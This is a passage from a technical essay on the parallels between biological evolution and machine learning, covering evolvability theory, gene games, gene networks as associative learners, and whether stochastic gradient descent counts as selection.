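| Organism's rule | Mutation | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₂ | (start) | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | add x₁ | 0.5 |
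| x₁, x₂ and x₄ | add x₄ | 0.75 |
| x₁ and x₄ | drop x₂ | 1 |

Even adding an irrelevant condition, x₃, to the starting rule raises its performance to 0.25, because the target is +1 only a quarter of the time and a stricter rule gives fewer false positives. Selection can remove x₃ later.

Valiant proved that a lineage can reach any monotone conjunction in this way when all combinations are equally likely. In his proof, the number of experiences per variant grows as the sixth power of n/ε, so doubling the number of conditions multiplies it by 64. This number is polynomial but large, and *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) notes that few researchers have used simulations to test whether functions that evolve in theory also evolve in practice.

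Parity functions are not evolvable. A parity function gives +1 when an odd number of the conditions on its list are +1. Suppose there are 20 conditions and the target is the parity of x₁ and x₃. The parity of x₁, x₃ and x₄ agrees with the target exactly half the time, as does every other incorrect parity function. A lineage that mutates among the million or so possible lists would score 0, with no sign of getting closer, until it happened upon the correct one.

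A learner that sees individual examples can solve the same problem easily. Each example and its right answer give one equation about which of the 20 conditions are on the list, and about 22 random examples are typically enough to solve for all of them. Parity functions are therefore learnable but not evolvable.

### Feldman's equivalence

Valiant's limit on parity follows from a result by Michael Kearns about learners that cannot see examples and can only ask for approximate averages over them. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) defines a correlational query as one in which the learner picks a function φ with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of φ(x)f(x), to within some tolerance. If the target f is "x₁ and x₄", the query φ = x₁ returns about 0.5 and φ = x₂ returns about 0.

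For any φ, the squares of its correlations with all the parity functions add up to at most 1, so at most 100 of them can have a correlation of 0.1 or stronger. A query that returns 0 with a tolerance of 0.1 therefore rules out at most 100 parity functions. Identifying the right one could take more than 10,000 queries when there are 20 conditions and more than 10²⁸ when there are 100. A finer tolerance does not solve the problem, because the tolerance can shrink only polynomially while the number of parity functions grows exponentially.

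An organism's performance is the answer to a correlational query, with r as φ, so a learner with these queries can imitate any evolutionary algorithm. In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved the converse, that every class learnable from correlational queries is evolvable. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states both theorems. According to *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), the proof of the converse builds an evolutionary algorithm that simulates the queries. It uses a mutation that succeeds only if the answer to a yes-or-no query is yes. The surviving genome then records the answer, and the next mutation can depend on it.

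This equivalence concerns which problems two processes can solve with polynomial resources, whereas the equivalences between selection and Bayes' rule or gradient descent concern how states change from step to step. Feldman's construction needs mutations tailored to the learning algorithm, and no theorem implies that real genomes mutate that way. The limits on what can evolve are more useful to a biologist than the results showing what can, because the limits hold for every representation and every scheme of mutation.

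*Evolution with Drifting Targets* proves that the equivalence still holds when the target changes slowly. Which learners evolution matches depends on how performance is measured, as Feldman showed in earlier papers summarised in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010). With some measures, evolution matches learners that can ask for averages of any kind, not only correlations. Evolution cannot learn parity functions with either kind of measure.

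The learner in Valiant's model is a lineage with one current rule, and the rest of the population tests variants of it. The model assumes that evolution can use only the average scores of these variants, because the relationship between genes and traits is too complicated for mutation to exploit. SGD doesn't have this restriction, since each step depends on the particular examples in the mini-batch, so a proof that something cannot evolve does not automatically show that SGD cannot learn it.

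The theory also covers only one stage of evolution, in which the target is given. Valiant suggests that complex organisms arise through many stages, and that the products of each stage make new targets attainable. His suggestion is plausible, but it doesn't specify which targets an environment sets or in what order.

### Genes as players in a game

Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, in *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014), model each gene as a learner. They consider a sexually reproducing population in which all fitnesses are close to 1, which biologists call weak selection. Their earlier version, *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), gives a short proof for organisms with one copy of each of two genes.

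The two genes are the players in a game. Each gene's possible moves are its alleles, the different versions in which it occurs, and the probability of each move is that allele's share of the population. Both players receive the same payoff, the fitness of the resulting combination of alleles. Economists call this a coordination game.

Let xᵢ be the share of allele i of the first gene, yⱼ the share of allele j of the second, and wᵢⱼ the fitness of an organism that carries both. If the alleles of the two genes occur independently of each other, the combination has a share of xᵢyⱼ. Adding up over the second gene's alleles gives

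xᵢ′ = xᵢ (Σ yⱼwᵢⱼ) / w̄

where w̄ is the population's average fitness. The sum in brackets is allele i's average fitness across all its possible partners, which Chastain and colleagues call its mixability. If every fitness is written as 1 + sΔᵢⱼ, where s is the strength of selection, the formula becomes a form of multiplicative weights with s as the learning rate.

The following example shows one generation, with fitness differences exaggerated to make the changes visible.

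| First gene | Fitness with b₁ (40%) | Fitness with b₂ (60%) | Average fitness | New share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ (25%) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 17% |
| a₂ (25%) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.32 | 33% |
| a₃ (50%) | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 50% |

An asexual population would eventually consist of only the fittest combination, here a₂ with b₁. Sexual reproduction keeps breaking combinations up, so selection favours alleles that do well in many combinations. Chastain and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why sex is so common despite its costs. They see breaking up successful combinations as the purpose of sex rather than one of its costs.

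The learner here is a position in the genome, and it learns a set of allele shares that no single organism contains. As they put it, "The genes are the players while the population stores the state." Dawkins's replicators correspond to the alleles, which are the moves in this game.

### What survives the criticisms

The match requires the two genes' alleles to occur independently, and *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015) shows that selection destroys that independence. In the example, which comes from that paper, a₂ would have 40.4% of the population after a second generation if the genes followed the rule. It has 40.1% if selection comes before recombination and the recombination rate is one half. Weak selection keeps such errors small only if recombination is frequent enough compared with selection. For genes that rarely recombine,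 the errors can build up until the population and the players reach different outcomes.

Meir and Parkes repair the theorem by averaging an allele's fitness over the partners it actually occurs with. Their version is exact for any strength of selection, recombination rate and starting population. It is close to a bookkeeping identity, since it amounts to the statement that an allele's share grows in proportion to the average fitness of its carriers, which is true because recombination reshuffles alleles without changing how common they are. The original theorem is approximate but can predict later allele shares from current ones. The repaired version cannot do this from allele shares alone, because they do not determine how often each pair of alleles occurs together.

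Multiplicative weights guarantees low regret, which Chastain and colleagues took to mean that each gene maximises its cumulative fitness plus a term for diversity. Meir and Parkes make a more serious criticism, that low regret follows whenever the population settles at an equilibrium, however poor. Suppose a₁b₁ has a fitness of 1.01, a₂b₂ has 1.05 and the two mixed combinations have 0.97. If a₁ and b₁ each start with an 80% share, a₁ averages 1.002 and a₂ only 0.986, so a₁ and b₁ take over. Neither gene then has any regret, because switching alone would lower its payoff from 1.01 to 0.97. The population stays at a₁b₁, whereas an asexual population with the same starting mix would have reached a₂b₂, the best combination.

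Meir and Parkes also simulated populations with eight alleles of one gene and five of the other, drawing 1,000 random fitness tables for each strength of selection. Most populations did not reach the best combination. Stronger selection made them settle faster but did not change how good the outcome was.

The 2012 version also argued that genetic diversity need not fall much, because many equilibria contain several alleles of each gene. Such equilibria exist but are unstable. In the example, a₁ and a₂ do equally well when b₁'s share is exactly two-thirds, but any small departure from that share grows. Barton (2016), in lecture notes on population genetics, points out that a population with one copy of each gene and constant fitnesses always ends up with a single allele of each.

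Barton had also written a commentary on the 2014 result with Sebastian Novak and Tiago Paixão. Population geneticists already had several equivalent descriptions of selection, and multiplicative weights adds one more. *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014), a summary by their institute, IST Austria, compares this to classical mechanics, which physicists can derive from either Newton's laws or the principle of least action. The summary calls the analogy between selection and the algorithm "a first step" towards exchanging methods between the fields.

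Edhan and Hellman (2025) use the game to study mutation in *Game changing mutation*. They assume independent alleles and continuous time, and prove that a population climbs to a local fitness peak. A new allele then adds a move to the game, which can mean that the old peak is no longer a peak. Suppose the population is stuck at a₁b₁ and a new allele a₃ appears, with a fitness of 1.03 alongside b₁ and 1.08 alongside b₂. Selection replaces a₁ with a₃, and any remaining copies of b₂ then spread, so the population reaches a fitness of 1.08 without passing through the combinations with a fitness of 0.97.

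### Gene networks as associative learners

In the game between genes, the fitness of each combination of alleles stays fixed. But genes also regulate one another during development, and the strengths of these regulatory connections can evolve. In 2016 the computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry argued that this lets evolution learn in a richer sense than just selecting the best of several variants.

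Suppose the adult value of trait i is the sum Σ bᵢⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ is the early activity of gene j and bᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from that gene to the trait. If log fitness has slope βᵢ with respect to trait i, it has slope βᵢgⱼ with respect to bᵢⱼ. If mutations to the connections are small and unbiased, selection therefore changes bᵢⱼ on average in proportion to βᵢgⱼ. This resembles Hebb's rule, by which a connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. The match is closest when selection has already pushed the genes' activities in the direction it favours. Connections then strengthen between traits that selection pushes in the same direction and weaken between traits that it pushes in opposite directions.

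For example, a network might have six genes whose early and adult activities are either + or −, and selection might have favoured the patterns +++ +++ and +++ −−− for equal lengths of time. Under Hebb's rule, the connections within the first three genes and within the last three all have a strength of 2, and the connections between the two groups cancel to zero. Each gene's adult activity then matches the majority of its group's early activities. The network can develop only four of the 64 possible patterns, the two that selection favoured and two new ones, −−− +++ and −−− −−−.

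The network has generalised, because it captured how the genes in each group always changed together. If the environment now favours −−− +++, two mutations in the first group are enough to switch all three genes. This helps if partial changes are harmful, as when several bones in a limb must lengthen together, but it is a handicap if the environment favours a pattern the network cannot produce, such as +−+ +++. As in machine learning, generalisation helps only when new problems share the structure of old ones.

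Watson, Günter Wagner and colleagues had simulated larger networks of this kind in 2014, letting the connections evolve while selection favoured different body patterns. The evolved networks could develop several previously selected patterns, restore a complete adult pattern from a damaged embryonic one, and combine parts of old patterns in new ways. Associative memories, which are neural networks trained by Hebb's rule, have the same abilities. The simulations show that selection for present fitness can produce these abilities without foresight, but they don't show how closely real gene networks resemble the simulated ones.

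In this account, the learner is the set of inherited connections, not the population as a distribution over types, and selection provides the feedback. A population whose members all had the same connections would still retain everything learned from past selection.

### Learning and the origin of new individuals

*Design for an Individual*, by Watson, Michael Levin and Christopher Buckley, extends the idea to the major transitions in evolution. These transitions are hard to explain because selection cannot act on the whole until relationships among its parts have made it a unit. Selection on the parts has to build those relationships, even though the parts end up serving the whole at their own expense.

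One existing answer is that the environment first groups organisms temporarily, as when mats of microbes form around reed stems, and selection then favors ways of staying grouped. Another is relatedness, since the cells of an animal mostly share the same genes. Watson and colleagues object that relatedness explains why related cells cooperate once they live together, but not how they came to live together. They also object that it does not apply to transitions that joined unrelated parts, such as the origin of complex cells from different bacteria.

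Their own proposal concerns how the parts' traits combine. If a larger value of a trait helps whatever the neighbours are like, then grouping can change how fast the trait spreads but not whether it does. The whole changes the direction of evolution only if a trait that helps in one context harms in another. The simplest case has the form of "exclusive or" (XOR), a logical function that is true when its two inputs differ.

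Suppose cells live in pairs and each cell has role A or B. A cell's fitness is 2 if its partner has the other role and 1 if they match. If cells pair at random, selection favours the rarer role until the two are equally common. Half the pairs still match at that point, so average fitness is 1.5 when it could be 2. A mixed pair also cannot pass on its advantage if it reproduces through a single cell, because that cell's descendants would all have the same role.

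Development can solve both problems. Suppose a mutant cell takes whichever role its partner has not taken. It always has a fitness of 2, so selection among cells favours it, and a pair founded by one such cell is always mixed. This requires no selection among pairs at the start. The example is easier than real transitions, though, because neither role involves a sacrifice, whereas the cells of an animal's body give up having descendants of their own.

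XOR also matters in machine learning, because a network with a single layer of weights cannot compute it. No weighted sum of the two inputs separates the cases where the output is 1 from those where it is 0. Networks with more layers can compute it. Watson and colleagues therefore hypothesise that transitions in individuality are the evolutionary counterpart of deep learning, and that this is a functional equivalence, not just an analogy. The link between XOR and division of labour is exact, but it is a hypothesis that the conditions for learning such functions are also the conditions for a new individual to evolve. Czégel and colleagues also matched transitions to learning the structure of a model, but in their account the transition depended on comparing average fitness between arrangements. In Watson and colleagues' account, it has to come from selection among the parts.

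### Evolution as multilevel learning

In 2022, the physicists Vitaly Vanchurin and Mikhail Katsnelson and the biologists Yuri Wolf and Eugene Koonin described the whole of evolution, including the origin of life, as learning at several levels at once. They started from a loss function that the system reduces over time and argued that replication and natural selection follow from it.

In Vanchurin's 2026 follow-up, the loss is the negative of Malthusian fitness, which is the logarithm of fitness. Genotypes correspond to a network's weights, which training adjusts, and phenotypes to the activity of its units. Fitness depends on the genotype only through the phenotype, much as a network's loss depends on its weights through the activity of its units.

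Vanchurin derives part of this. Lande's equation follows from the Price equation under the assumptions already described, and the chain rule then turns it into an equation for genotypes. For example, suppose a trait equals three times a genetic value whose variance is 0.01, and log fitness rises with the trait at a slope of 0.5. The genetic value changes by 0.01 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.015, so the trait changes by 0.045. Lande's equation gives the same answer, since the trait's variance is 0.09 and 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045.

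In the geometric part of the argument, Vanchurin measures the distance between two genotypes by how different their phenotypes are, and identifies the inverse of this metric with the population's genetic covariance. This inverse does not always exist. If two genes add to a single trait, for example, raising one and lowering the other can leave the phenotype unchanged. The distance between the two genotypes is then zero, so the metric has no inverse, even though the population may vary a great deal in that direction. The identification therefore needs at least as many independent traits as genetic dimensions.

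Other parts only redescribe evolution. Calling minus log fitness a loss, genotypes weights and phenotypes unit activities changes no prediction about any population. The multilevel claim, that similar learning dynamics recur at different scales, has more content in principle, but testing it requires a loss function and a set of adjustable quantities for each level. The follow-ups also conjecture that biological complexity, and possibly life itself, depended on evolution reaching an efficient regime similar to Adam's. Testing this conjecture would require noise measurements that biologists still lack.

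This theory is also the least specific about what learns. Any system whose variables change to reduce some loss would count as a learner, and Vanchurin's earlier work applies the same idea to the universe. A gene pool, an organism and a species could each qualify, whether or not it has offspring that inherit from it.

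## Whether gradient descent counts as selection without a population or reproduction

Biologists have usually held that natural selection needs a population whose members reproduce, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has neither. But some philosophers of biology now argue that selection does not need reproduction. The computer scientist Rudy Arthur argues that a broader kind of selection does not need a population either, and that SGD is an example of it.

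### One weight vector and Lewontin's conditions

SGD fails the first of Lewontin's conditions, variation among individuals, because its successive weight vectors never exist side by side.

Gradient descent lacks differential fitness for the same reason. Even if we count each update as a birth, every weight vector has exactly one offspring and then disappears, whether its loss was high or low. A lineage in which every parent has one offspring can change a great deal over the generations, but selection cannot be the cause.

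Heredity is less clear. In Lewontin's sense, it is a correlation between parents and offspring across a population, but each step of SGD has only one parent and one offspring, so there is no correlation to measure. Each new weight vector closely resembles the one before it, but a growing child has this continuity with its younger self too.

An SGD update may not count as reproduction. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) starts from the idea that reproduction produces a new individual of the same kind, mainly through the action of particular existing individuals, while growth only enlarges or changes an old one. Plants make this distinction hard to apply. A quaking aspen grove may look like thousands of trees, but they all grow from one root system, much as an oak's branches grow from one trunk. A violet sends out runners that become new plants, and the runners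 break easily. Godfrey-Smith concludes that reproduction comes in many forms and degrees. An SGD update looks more like growth than any of these cases does, since the new parameter vector never exists apart from the old one. Counting updates as reproduction would still not make SGD a form of selection, because each vector would have exactly one offspring.

### Selection without reproduction

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard also uses the aspen to argue that selection can act through persistence alone, a case described in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2020). A grove can live for thousands of years by sending up new trunks, and Bouchard treats it as one growing organism. Its trunks differ in how well they last, so selection can change the grove's make-up without any new organism appearing.

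Papale sees a serious flaw in this. If nothing replaces the members that die, the population will probably die out before it can accumulate improvements. Selection could then explain which members lasted longest, but not how a new adaptation arose.

In the simplest simulation in Bourrat's *From survivors to replicators* (2013), 5,000 entities each have a fixed chance of surviving a round, picked at random between 0 and 0.99, and none reproduces. On average, about 410 would survive ten rounds, and the average chance of surviving the next round would have risen from 0.5 to 0.91. The population improves only by losing its worse members, and it soon goes extinct. Bourrat calls this weak selection. A natural example is the weathering of granite, which destroys feldspar faster than quartz and so leaves beaches made mostly of quartz.

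Paradigmatic selection, the kind that can produce an eye, requires more than differences in survival. Bourrat adds the other requirements one at a time. If a mutant can reproduce but its offspring cannot, the population only takes longer to die out. If the offspring inherit the ability to reproduce, the population can maintain its size. It can accumulate improvements only when offspring also inherit their parents' advantages. Bourrat concludes that reproduction and heredity are adaptations, which can evolve in a population whose members at first could survive but not reproduce.

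Mathieu Charbonneau and Papale go further and argue that even paradigmatic selection does not need parents and offspring. Papale's revised conditions for weak selection are "memory", meaning the mix of types in a population carries over from one time to the next, and variation that affects fitness. Paradigmatic selection also needs "regeneration", a process that maintains the population's size.

Charbonneau illustrates selection without reproduction using bacteria that cannot divide. A researcher exposes them to a poison, counts the survivors of each type, and synthesises a new population in the same proportions as the survivors. After enough rounds, the most resistant type dominates even though none of the bacteria reproduced.

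In *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, Zhang and Li (2025) reply that the researcher is doing what a population would otherwise do. They compare the bacteria to a swimmer whose every movement is made by people underwater. They also reject Papale's main natural example, in which animals get their microbes from a shared pool instead of from their parents, so that an animal and its microbes form a unit without a line of descent. They argue that the two are not one unit of selection, because a mutation that killed the animal would do much less harm to the microbes, which could live elsewhere.

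Their other objection is that requiring "memory" excludes ordinary natural selection. Suppose half of a population is black and half is white, and each black individual has three black offspring while each white one has one white offspring. The next generation is 75% black. Memory is weak because the mix has changed a lot, yet this is a standard case of selection. This objection seems easier to answer. If we count each parent once for every offspring it has, the parents are also 75% black, matching the offspring.

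The disagreement matters for evolution strategies, where, as with Charbonneau's bacteria, no copy of the network has offspring of its own. The process could count as selection under Papale's conditions, since the copies vary, their scores affect the result, and the program replenishes them. On Zhang and Li's view, the lack of lineages would count against it, though they limit their argument to biology.

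The dispute over reproduction makes no difference for plain SGD, which updates a single model and so has no population. Bouchard's trunks, Bourrat's grains and Charbonneau's bacteria all form populations in which some members can outlast others, and Papale's conditions still require variation among individuals. *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, Hamant and colleagues, 2026) describes selection for persistence in tumours, microbial communities and other systems with no clear reproduction. It explicitly limits its framework to configurations that exist side by side, "not successive states of a single system", and excludes the biosphere because there is only one.

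### Arthur's combination lock

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, drops the population. One of his motives is the idea of Gaia, which treats life on Earth and its environment as one self-regulating system. Richard Dawkins objected that Gaia cannot evolve by natural selection, because there is only one of her and she has no daughters. Arthur accepts this but argues that natural selection is one case of a broader process, cumulative selection, which has three conditions:

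1. The features of a system vary randomly over time.
2. Some states of the system persist longer than others.
3. The current state persists about as long as recent states did.

A state's persistence is the time the system takes to change from it by some set amount. After a random change, the system soon changes again if its new state is less persistent, but stays there longer if the state is more persistent. The system will therefore probably be in a persistent state later.

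The main example is a combination lock, adapted from Dawkins and the philosopher Karen Neander. It has 23 wheels with 26 letters each, and the target is METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Arthur compares three ways of searching for it.

| Rule | Average number of spins | Time at one spin per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spin every wheel each time | 3.5 × 10³² | 10²⁵ years |
| Fix correct letters, but only in order from the left | 576 | 10 minutes |
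| Fix correct letters wherever they appear | just under 100 | a minute and a half |

The first figure is 26 to the power of 23. When the letters must come in order, the first takes 26 spins on average. Each later one takes 25, because there is a 1 in 26 chance that it is already right when its turn comes. If they can come in any order, the wait is short while many wheels are wrong. With ten wrong wheels, one comes right about every 2.6 spins, and only the last wheel needs 26.

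A random search with a billion locks spinning at once would still need about 10¹⁶ years. Arthur uses this to reject the suggestion that Earth is habitable just because there are many planets and one was bound to be lucky.

The third condition, memory, fails if correct wheels spin again too often. Arthur's formulas imply that the search breaks down when the chance of a correct wheel spinning again at each step exceeds about 1 in 550, or 1 in 23 if the letters must come in order.

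The lock does show that one object can reach an improbable state through random changes, without copies or competitors. But it makes the search easier than natural selection does, because each wheel stops as soon as its own letter is right. Suppose the lock showed only the total number of correct letters, and we spun one randomly chosen wheel at a time and undid any spin that lowered the total. The search would still be fast, at about 37 minutes, but it would take 23 times as long as with separate feedback on each wheel.

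A harder problem is that a population can persist in a state without being well adapted. To show that his conditions include natural selection, Arthur treats a whole population as one system, whose state is the share p of individuals with a fitness advantage s. The time it stays near a given state is then proportional to 1/(sp(1 − p)). By this measure, a population in which 1% have the advantage is as persistent as one in which 99% do, and both are about 25 times as persistent as an even mixture. The 1% population persists because few individuals have the advantage to pass on.

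### Is SGD cumulative selection?

Arthur argues that SGD meets all three conditions. The random choice of training examples makes the weights vary. Weights far from the optimum have large gradients and change quickly, while weights near it change slowly and so persist. The learning rate is small, so each state resembles the one before. Arthur concludes that SGD is "performing cumulative selection on the parameters".

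However, the variation is not random in the way the lock's is. In the one-weight model, with the weight at 1.0, the three possible pairs of examples would raise it by 0.4, 0.3 or 0.1. How far the weight moves depends on chance, but all three moves are towards the best value, 2.33, whereas a blind mutation would go the wrong way half the time.

SGD also differs from a mutating lineage in the order of events. In the lineage, a mutation arises by chance, and its effect on fitness then determines whether it stays. SGD first calculates which change should reduce the loss, then makes it without checking the result, so the change stays even if the loss goes up.

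The method also works without randomness. If the program uses the full dataset at every step, the distance between the weight and its best value, 2.33, shrinks by a fifth each time, and after 20 steps the weight is within 0.02 of that value. Arthur's definition excludes this procedure because nothing varies randomly, but it follows the same rule as SGD and reaches the same weight.

The slow steps near the optimum are also a poor match for survival, because the program can reach the optimum without them. If it always moved the weight downhill by exactly 0.1, no value along the way would last longer than another, but the weight would still reach 2.3 in 13 steps. The equivalent change to the lock, letting correct wheels keep spinning, would make the search random again.

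We can also keep the differences in persistence but remove the direction, by giving each step its usual length and letting a coin toss decide whether the weight goes up or down. The steps would still shrink near the optimum, so the weight would tend to get stuck there, typically coming within 0.02 of it after about 200 steps. This procedure does fit Arthur's conditions. But the weight would get stuck wherever the slope was close to zero, at a maximum of the loss as readily as at a minimum.

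SGD's weights can persist for a long time on a flat plateau where the loss is high. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes every weight persist ten times as long without improving any of them. Even the best weight, 2.33, does not persist when each step uses one random example, because the next update moves it by 0.07 or 0.13.

Arthur anticipates the objection about direction and replies that including biased searches does little harm. He compares SGD to selective breeding, where people control the variation among offspring. Breeding still meets Lewontin's conditions, although we don't call it natural selection.

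A farmer who breeds from the cows that give the most milk chooses the parents, but random mutation and the reshuffling of genes still make some calves better and others worse, and the farmer then chooses among them. SGD directs the change itself, with no later choice among variants. It is closer to an engineer who works out which genetic edit would raise a crop's yield, makes it, and replants the whole field with the edited plant. The crop would improve, but not because some plants in the field did better than others.

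Arthur excludes a sieve that sorts beads by size because it only filters what is already there. SGD creates new states, but nothing filters them. Arthur says he includes SGD "mostly to stimulate ideas", and it is a much weaker case than the lock. Cumulative selection is supposed to explain how random changes can produce something complex in a reasonable time. We don't need it to explain a network trained by SGD, because the gradient gives a direction at every step.

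### Batches and past weights as populations

Frank considers two candidates for SGD's population, the mini-batch and the sequence of weight vectors during training. Frank argues that optimizers such as Adam replace a population spread over space with one spread over time, because they combine gradients from many past positions.

| Proposed population | What varies | What gets copied | What competes |
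| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples in a batch | The slope each example gives | Nothing | Nothing, though examples can pull the weights in opposite directions |
| Successive weight vectors | The weights at different steps | Each vector, with changes, into the next | Nothing, because every vector has one successor |
| Past gradients in Adam | The slopes at different steps | A running average | Nothing, because old gradients fade at a fixed rate |

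In the first mini-batch of the one-weight model, the two examples gave slopes of −2 and −6, so the second contributed three-quarters of the step. But this does not increase its share of the dataset or its chance of appearing in the next batch. Both examples also test the same weight, so they are more like one generation's environment, which is how Grimmer pictures a mini-batch, than like competing animals.

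Suppose Adam's running average of gradients keeps 90% of its value at each step. A gradient from ten steps ago then still affects the current update with 35% of its original weight, whether the step it contributed to lowered or raised the loss.

Frank has a stronger case for training in which noise dominates. When the gradient is weak, the weights wander, and the places they visit over a long period can have the same distribution as a population spread out in space. But if 80 of 100 separate runs ended up in one valley, each would have wandered there on its own, without multiplying or pushing another out. The runs would not even differ in survival, as the grains do in Bourrat's example, where quartz outlasts feldspar.

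Engineers often save a model's weights at intervals during training and keep the version that makes the fewest errors on data held out from training. The saved versions exist together and differ in their chances of being kept, so this is selection in Price's broad sense, like picking the best apples. It is not cumulative unless training restarts from the version they kept.

Frank describes methods that train several networks with gradient steps and sometimes replace a weak network with a clone of a strong one. The networks vary, the better ones leave more copies, and the copies keep what the originals learned, so improvements accumulate. This meets Lewontin's conditions, although gradients produce most of the variation. The population consists of whole networks, and SGD changes each one during its lifetime.

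### Search with and without copying

Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, found similar confusion in theories that call the brain Darwinian. The best known is Gerald Edelman's "neural Darwinism", in which groups of neurons that respond well to a stimulus develop stronger connections. The Price equation describes this process if a group's probability of responding is treated as its fitness. But no group passes its pattern of connections to another, so Fernando and colleagues call the theory selectionist rather than Darwinian.

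Some accounts of true Darwinian evolution require what John Maynard Smith called units of evolution, which are entities that multiply and have offspring that resemble them, sometimes imperfectly. A fire multiplies but does not pass on differences, and a mule is alive but does not multiply, so neither qualifies.

Fernando and colleagues apply the same test to Sebastian Seung's model synapse, which is closer to SGD. The synapse releases its chemical signal at random. A reward after a release makes releases more likely, and a reward after a failure to release makes them less likely. Seung described the result as a random walk biased towards reward, or "stochastic gradient ascent". Unlike in SGD, the variation is blind, and the outcome determines which behaviour becomes more likely. Fernando and colleagues still deny that the synapse is Darwinian, because nothing in it replicates. Blind variation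 and copying are therefore separate requirements, and plain SGD lacks both.

Copying matters because it lets one unit build on what another has found. Suppose a solution requires two discoveries in sequence, and each searcher has a 1% chance per round of making the next one. If 100 searchers work separately, the first to make both will need about 14 rounds on average. If every discovery is immediately copied to all the searchers, they will need about three. Copying can also do harm, since all 100 searchers would follow a discovery that leads to a dead end.

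In an example from Fernando and colleagues, a chemist making random RNA sequences 100 letters long would need at least a billion of them for an even chance of finding one simple working molecule. In simulations with copying, mutation and selection, a population of 10,000 molecules typically reaches its target in about 100 generations, or a million tests. The comparison is rough because the targets differ.

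Independent hill-climbers, each following its own slope, do not get this benefit, and neither do 100 separate SGD runs, however well each one improves. A lone searcher in the example would need 200 rounds even if copying were allowed, because there would be no other searcher to copy. A single SGD run also has no others to copy, but it can calculate a direction, while the searcher has to guess.

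## What could be a unit of selection inside a training run

A single run of SGD trains one weight vector, so there are no other networks for it to compete with. But that vector has many parts, and some grow during training while others shrink. If one part grows at another's expense, the parts may behave like types in a population even though the network as a whole does not.

### A replicator equation without copying

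Suppose a program adjusts numbers u₁, u₂, … while keeping the sum of their squares at 1, so that they mark a point on a sphere of radius 1. The squares, xᵢ = uᵢ², are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be treated as shares. If each unit of xᵢ adds fᵢ to performance, total performance is Σ fᵢxᵢ, which is f̄, the average of the fᵢ weighted by those shares.

The slope of performance with respect to uᵢ is 2fᵢuᵢ. Following this slope would take the point off the sphere, so the program subtracts the part that points straight outwards, 2f̄uᵢ. This leaves

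duᵢ/dt = 2uᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Because xᵢ is the square of uᵢ, it changes 2uᵢ times as fast as uᵢ does:

dxᵢ/dt = 4xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

This is the replicator equation at four times the usual speed. If two shares each start at 0.5 and have f values of 3 and 1, the first initially rises at a rate of 2 and the second falls at the same rate. But the program holds only one list of numbers and overwrites it at every step, so nothing reproduces.

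The sphere makes one share displace another. Without it, each xᵢ would grow at the rate 4xᵢfᵢ, whatever the others did. After 0.25 units of time, the two amounts would be 10.0 and 1.36. The second would have nearly tripled, but its share of the total would have fallen from 50% to 12%. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* shows more generally that when quantities grow in proportion to their own size, as in the Lotka–Volterra equations ecologists use for interacting species, their shares obey a replicator equation. A falling share is therefore not evidence that one part has taken anything from another.

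The replicator equation also depends on the program adjusting the square roots of the shares. Suppose two options have f values of 1 and 0, and the better one has a share of 1%. The better option grows at very different speeds depending on whether gradient ascent adjusts the shares directly, their square roots, or the logits of a softmax function.

| What the program adjusts | Initial growth rate of the 1% share |
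| --- | --- |
| The shares | 0.5 |
| Their square roots | 0.04 |
| Softmax logits | 0.0002 |

Gradient descent gives the replicator equation only when it is run on the square roots of the shares. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) shows that, for a family of transformations that includes squaring, gradient descent on the transformed weights is equivalent to descent on the original ones with each step rescaled according to their current values. With squaring, the slope is multiplied by 4xᵢ, so a smaller share changes more slowly for the same slope.

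Sometimes gradient descent gives a replicator equation without any transformation. *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent* (2025) studies a model of learning in neurons in which a set of probabilities follows dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(pᵢ − Σpⱼ²). This is both gradient descent on a loss and a replicator equation in which each type's fitness equals its own share, so the most common type takes over. With two probabilities, one that starts at 0.6 reaches 0.96 after five units of time.

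### Growth with and without a shared limit

Few networks square their weights, but any network with several layers multiplies weights together, which has a similar effect. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analyzes this effect in linear networks, which apply no nonlinear function between layers. In these networks, the correct relationship between inputs and outputs splits into "modes", each linking one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with a strength s.

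If u and v are the weights that carry a mode through the two layers, the network's own strength for that mode is a = uv. Gradient descent on the squared error changes u at the rate v(s − uv) and v at the rate u(s − uv). If u and v start out equal, they stay equal, and

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is logistic growth, which ecologists use to model a species filling its habitat. A mode grows almost exponentially while it is small and levels off at s.

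If two modes with strengths of 3 and 1 both start at 0.01, and each has its own hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output), each mode reaches its own maximum. The stronger mode reaches half its maximum after 0.95 units of time and the weaker one after 2.30.

Now suppose the network has only one hidden unit, which both modes must use. If the weights in the two layers again start out equal, the equations of Saxe and colleagues reduce to

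daᵢ/dt = 2aᵢ(sᵢ − a₁ − a₂)

so each mode's growth leaves less room for the other.

| Time | Two hidden units: strong mode | Two hidden units: weak mode | One hidden unit: strong mode | One hidden unit: weak mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.07 | 1.68 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 2.89 | 0.17 | 2.87 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.97 | 3.00 | under 0.000001 |

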